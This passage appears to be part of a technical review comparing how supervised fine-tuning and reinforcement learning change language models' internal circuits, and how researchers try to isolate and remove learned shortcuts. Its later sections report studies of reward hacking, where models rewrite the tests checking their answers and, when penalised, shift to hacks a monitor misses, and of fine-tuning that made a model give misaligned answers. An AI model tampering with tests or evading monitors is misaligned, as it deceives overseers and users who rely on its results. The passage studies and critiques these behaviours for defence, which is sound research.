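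Yan and colleagues studied a model's answers to one problem by converting the states after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. The problem says that −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 has the solution a < x < b and asks for a + b, which is 4. When the model answered correctly, the MLP block in layer 23 pushed strongly towards "4". When it answered 3, blocks in layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but a signal in layer 19 was weaker. The researchers read this as a stored answer that needs a strong enough trigger. But in the failed attempt the model did not add 1 to the upper bound and used b = 4, so the push towards "4" could have come from that incorrect value.

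They also scaled ten neurons per layer up or down. In layer 18, scaling up raised accuracy on the leaked tests by 4.4 points, and scaling down lowered it by 3.8. They favoured neurons that promote the right answer's tokens, so amplifying them could help whether or not the answer came from memory.

A more selective intervention halved the activations of 50 neurons in layer 19, but only for questions that a classifier flagged because their internal states resembled those of leaked questions. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. Accuracy on the 128 fell from 100% to 85%. A paired test gave p ≈ 0.000004, but this is weak evidence about the neurons, because the 128 questions were chosen for being answered correctly and their accuracy could not rise. Halving 50 random neurons on the same questions would provide the missing comparison.

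Results from other Qwen models support the general idea better than the exact location. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B also showed signs of memorisation and improved under misleading rewards, but copying its middle layers into its base model had no comparable effect. On balance, the results suggest that training made an existing ability to recall answers more active, with changes spread over much of the network.

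There is firmer evidence that reinforcement learning can activate existing computation, though it concerns a skill rather than a shortcut. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering or skip this step when the prompt contains an empty reasoning section. They trained the model only in the second mode, and its accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Before training, the model reached 74% when allowed to reason.

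They then compared the original model's internal states in its two modes on the same text, and found eight directions per layer that captured the difference. Restoring the original values along these directions in the trained model removed 75% of the gain, and putting the trained model's values into the original model produced a considerable part of it. Because the researchers chose the directions before looking at what training had changed, this is a fairer test than one on neurons chosen for promoting the right answer. Multiplying the weight changes by up to 3 raised accuracy to at most 72%, which never exceeded the accuracy of the original model's reasoning mode, so training had mostly given the model access to something it could already do.

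### What the two objectives do to a conflict item

Neither of these experiments includes a supervised model, so they can't show that reinforcement learning is special. A simple calculation shows what the objectives alone should change. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, write both kinds of update in the same form:

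update = average of (weight × ∇ log p(response))

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. Supervised fine-tuning gives every response in its dataset a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning weights the model's own samples by their rewards.

Take the mistaken user again, with two options, a reward of 1 for the right answer C and 0 for B. If p is the probability of C and m is the margin, the average updates are

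supervised: (1 − p) ∇m

reinforcement learning: p (1 − p) ∇m

The supervised and reinforcement learning updates contain the same ∇m, so on this item they differ only in size. Both methods divide the change in the same proportions between the core evidence, the shortcut signal and the components that read that signal. Neither objective favours suppression over rerouting.

| Margin before the update | Probability of C | Size of supervised update | Size of reinforcement learning update |
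|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Supervised fine-tuning updates the model most on the items where the shortcut is strongest, whereas reinforcement learning updates it very little on those items because the model almost never samples the right answer. Many reinforcement learning methods rescale the rewards within a group of samples, which reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

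The calculation covers a single small update and a one-token answer. Over many updates, the two methods can produce different models because they weight the training items differently. When the answer includes written reasoning, supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate every step of the given solution, whereas a reward for the final answer reinforces any steps that led to it, including recall of a memorised answer.

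### Heads and connections

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and looked for the attention heads that matter for chemistry questions. To find them, they replaced heads' outputs with those from an altered question and searched for a small set of heads whose replacement was enough to make the model give the altered question's answer.

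The starting model's circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original heads, while the reinforcement learning model's had about 296 and kept 68%. But circuits this large overlap a lot by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The supervised model's overlap was therefore only 6 percentage points above chance, compared with 17 for the reinforcement learning model's.

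A bigger problem is that reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the experiment compares one model with the same model after more training. If the supervised stage really removed 48% of the original heads from the circuit, reinforcement learning must have restored some of them rather than preserved them. The paper also doesn't give the learning rates. The outputs of the reinforcement learning model had moved further from those of the starting model, which is evidence against the common explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it keeps the model's outputs close to the original.

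Zhang and colleagues used public models with about 7 billion parameters and compared each supervised checkpoint with its successor after further training. Two successors came from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, and one from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning method. The fourth came from repeated rounds of DPO. The researchers estimated how much the loss on a model's own answer would change if they removed each connection between an attention or MLP block and a later block:

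effect of a connection ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving block) · (output of the sending block)

The comparison used mathematics questions that both models answered correctly and at similar length. The table gives the changes on problems from MATH, a large set of competition problems, for the first part of each answer, up to a tenth of the average answer length. Entropy is higher when connection strengths vary more, and kurtosis is higher when a few connections are far stronger than the rest.

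| Model and further training | Average strength | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +19% | +44% | −38% |
| Mistral, PPO | +14% | +48% | −32% |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | +24% | +77% | −28% |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −1% | −16% | −11% |

Results on two other mathematics tests mostly followed the same pattern, with more exceptions for very short parts of the answers. After GRPO and PPO, the models seem to use more of their connections and rely less on a few strong ones. Further training in general, rather than reinforcement learning, may be the cause, since no model in the comparison received more supervised training instead. The average also doesn't distinguish connections that help the answer from those that harm it, so a stronger shortcut and a stronger competitor would both raise it.

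### Features after training on the same problems

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of the two methods. Shi, Han and colleagues trained two copies of each starting model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. Both methods raised mathematics scores, but supervised fine-tuning often lowered scores outside mathematics.

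| Model and test | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions (SciQ) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions (SciQ) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

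To compare the models internally, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of a middle layer. This is a network that rebuilds the states of two models from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one output vector for each model, and the relative size of these vectors shows which model uses it more:

score = ‖tuned vector‖ / (‖tuned vector‖ + ‖original vector‖)

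A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, 1 that only the tuned model uses it, and 0 that only the original does. Most features scored near 0.5 after either method. Supervised training left many more features near 1 and a noticeable number near 0, while reinforcement learning left few at either end. The 50 features most specific to the supervised model appeared early in training and stayed largely the same, but the 50 most specific to the reinforcement learning model kept changing until near the end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed similar patterns.

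A score near 0 suggests that fine-tuning weakened a feature, but it doesn't distinguish suppression from deletion. The crosscoder's training penalises the length of every output vector, so the crosscoder may drop a feature that the tuned model still uses weakly. Even with a score of 0.5, later layers in the tuned model may have stopped using the feature.

Shi and colleagues also selected features that became more active on questions that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. All five non-mathematical tests shared 50 such features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the trained models turned 14% to 46% of the right answers wrong. Holding them at a high value in the starting models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong ones.

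These percentages have the same weakness as the test on the 128 MATH-500 questions. The trained model began at 100% and the starting model at 0%, so any disturbance would move the scores in the expected direction. On four-option questions, random answers would correct a quarter of the wrong ones. The 56% on SciQ is well above this, but the 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) is below it. The selected features might also have more to do with answering in the right format than with reasoning. Qwen3-4B began at 20.1% on five-option common-sense questions, no better than guessing, though it could probably have answered many of them correctly.

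The 2025 workshop paper *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also uses crosscoders to study supervised training on written reasoning. It finds that the model repurposes features it shares with the base model and suppresses features that only the base model uses. When the training was repeated, blocking updates connected with the shared features kept the model from learning to reason, but blocking updates connected with the base-only features did not.

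So in this case supervised fine-tuning suppressed features unnecessarily. It might also suppress a shortcut that the training data gave no reason to remove. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly found that supervised training rewrites features with no direct connection to the task. Neither work tests whether reinforcement learning does this less. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 94% to 97% of its 1,000 most active features through reinforcement learning, but it includes no supervised model for comparison.

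*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Adding fixed vectors to the base models at suitable moments recovered about 76% of the improvement in four reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% in four trained on another model's reasoning. The paper concludes that this kind of supervised training installs new mechanisms, whereas the workshop paper concludes that it reuses old ones. Both could be right if supervised training combines existing features in ways that a fixed vector can't reproduce.

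### What else differs between the runs

| Comparison | Same starting point | Same problems | Same responses | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | yes | yes | no | 50 times higher for supervised training |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | no | same task | no | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | no | no | no | set by each model's developers |

Even the experiment by Shi and colleagues varies more than the objective. The supervised model imitated solutions written by the larger model Qwen3-32B, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts. The learning rate was 0.00005 for supervised training and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning. A larger rate alone could produce more new features and more lost ones. The learning rate also affected whether Jain and colleagues' compiled model could recover its old counting ability. *Does Math Reasoning Improve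 General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), where the 47,000 problems come from, also reports larger internal shifts after supervised training, but this doesn't show whether the objective or the size of the updates caused them.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the data are suitable, and attributes many of its reported weaknesses to restricted data. A theoretical analysis in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning generalises partly because it learns all the correct answers to a question equally. Supervised fine-tuning on several correct solutions to each problem might have a similar effect.

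The two methods also differ in feedback on intermediate steps. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the supervised model saw complete solutions, while the reinforcement learning model was scored only on its final answer. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that also gets rewards for its intermediate steps. In this setting, reinforcement learning learns the whole chain of steps at once, while supervised training learns them one by one when it isn't given the correct earlier steps as input. The paper therefore recommends accounting for this kind of feedback when comparing the methods.

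Sampling temperature can change the outcome even when the objective stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make answers more random). Accuracy reached 51.2% at a temperature of 0.6 but only about 36.5% at 1.0, where the model's connections also strengthened less. The researchers see this as evidence that stronger and more varied connections cause the improvement. But the model could equally have learned less from the noisier samples, and its connections could have changed less as a result.

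These comparisons show that reinforcement learning, as researchers usually run it, tends to preserve more of a model's internal features than supervised training on another model's solutions. They don't show that the reward causes this difference. They also don't measure a shortcut on conflict items, and a method that preserves more of the starting model may well preserve more of its shortcuts. When researchers did look at shortcuts, reinforcement learning usually made them stronger, as with user cues in Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 and probably with memorised answers in Qwen. Supervised training and DPO made Qwen2.5-1.5B rely on the prompt over its memory, but reinforcement learning had little effect.

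One more training run would separate many of these explanations. For a reward of 1 or 0, the average reinforcement learning update on a prompt equals

P(right answer) × average of ∇ log p(response) over the model's own right answers

Apart from the factor in front, this is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. To separate the effect of the objective from the source of the responses, a researcher could train three copies of a model with a known shortcut, one on another model's solutions, one on the model's own correct solutions, and one with rewards. The copies would be comparable if all three were trained on fresh samples and their weights changed by similar total amounts. The researcher could then patch the shortcut's output between each copy and the starting model to measure how much of the signal remained. If the copy trained on its own solutions resembled the one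 trained with rewards, the source of the responses would explain the difference from the third copy better than the objective.

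## Can a shortcut be separated from the skill and removed on purpose?

Removing a shortcut on purpose is another way to test how a model stores it. If the shortcut and the skill depend on separate parts of the network, a researcher can remove the shortcut without damaging the skill. In the mistaken-user example, the core evidence pushes 1 point towards C and the shortcut head pushes 2 points towards B. If the head does nothing else, removing it leaves a margin of 1 for C, with or without the user's remark. If the head also supplies 0.8 points of the core evidence, removing it leaves a margin of only 0.2. The model still answers correctly, but it would now get slightly harder questions wrong, even without a remark.

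A clean removal should raise accuracy on conflict items without lowering it on questions that lack the cue. The shortcut should also not return under new prompts or further training. If it does, the removal may have blocked only one of several routes.

### Cutting the small pieces of a weight update

*Shortcuts in the Tail* applies this test to shortcuts that models learn during fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, the researchers subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference by singular value decomposition:

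ΔW = W_tuned − W_start = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest, and the small ones form the tail. Truncation adds only the first k pieces to the starting weights, without further training.

Truncation leaves the starting weights intact, so it can remove only what fine-tuning added. It could not remove a shortcut learned in pretraining, like the one in Laya. In that case ΔW would contain the correction, and truncating it might bring the shortcut back.

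The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks. In one, comments that mention an identity group are more often labelled toxic. In the other three, word overlap between two texts goes with a particular label. The researchers measured the gap between accuracy on the majority group, where the cue usually helps, and on the minority group. Keeping 5% to 20% of the pieces reduced this gap by 23% to 68% in the 12 combinations of model and task, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. (The paper's abstract mentions a fivefold reduction, but 68% is only about threefold.)

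Overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on one group falls. If a test has two groups of equal size, scores of 90% and 70% have the same average as 85% and 75%. A smaller gap at the same average therefore means that the majority group got worse. Similarly, scaling down attention to a user's suggestion also removed the benefit of correct suggestions. The method itself needs no group labels, but the researchers needed them to find the k that reduced the gap most.

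They propose that strong, general patterns end up in the first pieces and weaker, less consistent shortcuts in the tail. But truncation also moves the whole model back towards its starting point, which could shrink the gap without any separation. Suppose the starting model has core evidence of 1 and no shortcut, and fine-tuning adds 2 to the core evidence and 4 to the shortcut. If a share r of the whole update remains, the margin on a conflict item is

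1 + 2r − 4r = 1 − 2r

The full update gives −1, and a quarter of it gives 0.5. The item becomes correct even though the skill and the shortcut shrank by the same factor.

Two controls are evidence against this explanation. Keeping the smallest pieces, or a random selection, gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap. However, the largest 20% of the pieces contain more of the update than a random 20%, so these controls changed the size of the remaining update as well as its content. Multiplying all of ΔW by a constant would be a better comparison.

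A third control fits the proposed explanation poorly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on film reviews with a marker in every negative review and no positive ones. On a test where the marker was uninformative, accuracy was about 51%, compared with 88% before fine-tuning. Keeping only the first 5% of the pieces brought accuracy back to 87%. The paper argues that truncation could only undo the update because there was no skill to separate from the shortcut. But the marker was the most consistent pattern in the data, so if such patterns collect in the first pieces, much of the shortcut should have survived. Its disappearance suggests that keeping so few pieces weakens whatever fine-tuning taught.

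Unwanted behaviour can also lie in the first piece of a matrix's update. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) examines personas and political slants that models pick up from training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code, which also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They took the first piece of each matrix's update, then repeated the training from the start while blocking changes along those pieces. Misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of the test prompts, compared with 93.9% without the block.

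They reason that a persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions, so the persona dominates the first piece. A cue such as word overlap is less uniform across examples than a persona. The training methods also differed, since this experiment used LoRA and the truncation experiments updated all the weights. So neither end of the order is a reliable place to look for a shortcut.

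### Pruning influential neurons

Other researchers remove neurons instead of pieces of the update. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, look for neurons that drive confident predictions through patterns specific to one dataset. They score each MLP neuron by integrated gradients, a method that increases the neuron's weight w gradually from zero and adds up the effect on the model's highest logit, M:

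score = w ∫₀¹ M′(αw) dα = M(w) − M(0)

The integral equals the difference between its endpoints, so a single neuron's score is just how much zeroing that neuron's weight affects the model's preferred answer. That answer may be right or wrong, so a high score means the neuron is influential, but not necessarily harmful.

To find harmful neurons, the researchers prune the highest-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons in one layer at a time and keep the combination of layer and percentage that does best on ten examples. This step requires the correct answers to those examples. They then test the pruned model on new questions from the same benchmark.

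| Model and task | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 63.5% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five-way sentiment (SST5) | 42.5% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, two-way sentiment (SST2) | 88.0% | 92.4% |

Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 10.3 points on every English task in all four models. Pruning random neurons changed almost nothing in most cases, which shows that the selected neurons matter more than average but not that they carry a shortcut. Ali and colleagues planted no cue and used no conflict items, and the new questions came from the same source as the ten examples. A general preference for one answer could explain some of the gains, as it could for the layers that Harmful Layer Suppression penalises.

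The result of one of their own checks is also hard to explain if the search works by finding layers that cause errors. When the search used ten examples that the model already answered correctly, BoolQ accuracy reached 85.3%, compared with 79.8% when it used ten that the model got wrong. Pruning can't raise a perfect score, so with the correctly answered examples the search could only avoid removing combinations of layers that the model needed.

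A more selective edit removes one direction from a component's output and leaves the rest. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, did this in five reasoning models that irrelevant details in mathematics problems could mislead. Such details aren't strictly shortcuts, because they never predicted the answer, but problems with and without them make a good matched test. From 20 pairs where the model solved only the original problem, the researchers calculated directions d that separated its internal states in the two cases. They then changed the output weights of selected neurons and heads:

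W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

After this edit, those components can no longer write along d, whatever their input. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points on problems with irrelevant details and by 2 points on the originals. The relative gap between the two fell from 17.6% to 2.5%. However, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 73.5% to 71.3% on one set of original problems, so the edit didn't fully preserve the skill in every test.

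The edit covered a quarter of the neurons that contributed positively to one direction and all the heads that contributed positively to the other. The harmful signal could therefore be separated by direction even though it was spread over many components. The directions also capture overthinking, in which a model keeps doubting sound steps, so part of the improvement may have little to do with the irrelevant details.

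### Two rules in one circuit or two

Whether fine-tuning can change one behaviour without disturbing another may depend on how pretraining arranged them. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two-layer transformers. Each prompt shows four strings of letters, either all followed by their first letter or all followed by their last, and the model must apply the same rule to a fifth string. The two rules compete to determine the answer, as a shortcut and a skill do, although neither rule is a shortcut.

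In mixed pretraining, half of the prompts followed each rule throughout. In staggered pretraining, 90% of the prompts followed the copy-last rule at first, and that share gradually fell to half. All 100 staggered models learned to apply both rules to new strings, but only 22 of the 100 mixed models did. The later comparisons use only those 22.

The researchers next patched the inputs to the second layer. They changed the four examples to follow the other rule, then restored the attention heads' queries, keys or values, or the MLP block's input, from the original prompt. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each patch recovered.

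| Restored input | Staggered, copy-first | Staggered, copy-last | Mixed, copy-first | Mixed, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Values | 20% | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| MLP block | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

In mixed models, both rules depend on the keys. In staggered models, copy-first depends mainly on the keys and copy-last on the MLP block. Ablating the second layer's attention confirmed the difference. In staggered models, it reduced copy-first accuracy to 2% and left copy-last at 99%, while in mixed models it reduced copy-first to 52% and copy-last to 43%.

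Even the staggered models had some redundancy. They could apply the copy-last rule without second-layer attention, yet restoring the keys and values together also fully recovered the rule.

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to output a refusal token whenever one of the rules applied, while 10% of the examples still required a normal answer under the other rule. Staggered models seldom refused when the other rule applied. Mixed models often did early in fine-tuning, but then recovered. Across many training settings, models with more specialised components made fewer wrong refusals (a correlation of −0.70). In four-layer models the correlation was only −0.21, so the link may be weak in large language models.

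This fine-tuning changed how the models responded to a rule but didn't delete it. Patching showed that refusal depended largely on the same second-layer inputs that had carried the rules before, so the models were still detecting the rule. A second experiment used sentences that had to obey rules, such as one linking a person's pet to their taste in music. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated violations from freely generated text, but prompts designed to trigger a rule still produced some. These prompts produced more violations in models pretrained with a constant share of violations than in models pretrained with few at first.

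### Collecting unwanted behaviour in a removable part

Fine-tuning can also create the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. This is close to a shortcut, because a model that passes the tests has usually solved the problem but may have tampered with the tests instead.

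The researchers add two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer and freeze the original weights. A monitor flags answers it classifies as hacks. Flagged answers update only the "forget" adapter, while all other answers update both. For part of the training, the researchers train the other adapter on its own so that it works without the forget adapter, which they delete after training.

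Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where the model could rewrite the test that checked its answer. Their monitor caught only one type of hack. When they penalised flagged answers instead of using routing, the model switched to a type that the monitor missed and used it about 26% of the time. With routing, the model hacked on 1.6% of prompts after the deletion, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. Its score on puzzles where hacking was impossible rose from 60.2% to 79.2%.

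Routing probably worked so well here because the detectable hack already earned full reward, which left little reason to discover others. It can fail when the forget adapter doesn't cover the hacks the monitor misses. In one small experiment on addition, swapping the detectable and undetectable hacks left the final model hacking about 60% of the time.

### Costs and the shortcut's return

| Source | What researchers remove or change | Effect on unwanted behaviour | Effect on the skill | Test for return |
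|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shortcuts in the Tail* | 80–95% of the pieces of the update | gap falls by 23–68% | loss of less than 2 points | none |
| Ali and colleagues | influential neurons in one layer | not measured | gain of 0.6–10.3 points | none |
| Bruijns and colleagues | response to one rule | model refuses that rule | little disturbance after staggered pretraining | prompts that trigger rules, in a separate task |
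| Ward and colleagues | an added adapter | hacking falls to 1.6% | gain of 19 points over the starting model | prompts that request hacks, in another model |

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a supervised version of their method, and the model then hacked on none of 99 programming tasks, even when the prompt told it to. The untrained model hacked on about 30%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, and prompting can't show how quickly further training would restore the behaviour. None of the four projects retrained its edited model on data where the unwanted behaviour is rewarded again.

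The insecure-code experiment comes closer to such a test, because training continued on the same data with a block in place. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction calculated from labelled answers, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. They think the model began using other directions for the persona, which would mean that training had rerouted computation around the block. When they instead blocked the first piece of the update in every matrix, misaligned answers stayed at zero for three passes.

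Routing and staggered pretraining make behaviours easier to separate, so their success shows only that separation is possible. The controls, which used neither method, are more informative about ordinary fine-tuning. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so training without routing had not confined hacking to that adapter. Mixed pretraining likewise put both copying rules in one pathway, and fine-tuning then built refusal on that pathway without first separating the rules.

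Truncation is the only one of the four methods tested on known shortcuts after ordinary fine-tuning. It can remove much of a learned shortcut with little loss of average accuracy, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning had stored the shortcut separately from the skill. On toxic comments, truncating only the MLP blocks or only the later layers achieved much of the reduction in the smallest model, but no such subset did in the largest. A researcher would therefore have to search each fine-tuned model separately, especially since circuits can also move during training.

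A failed removal doesn't prove that the shortcut and the skill are inseparable either, because the researcher may have removed the wrong kind of unit. In Laya, for example, ablating heads failed, but blocking the attention from markers to names worked.
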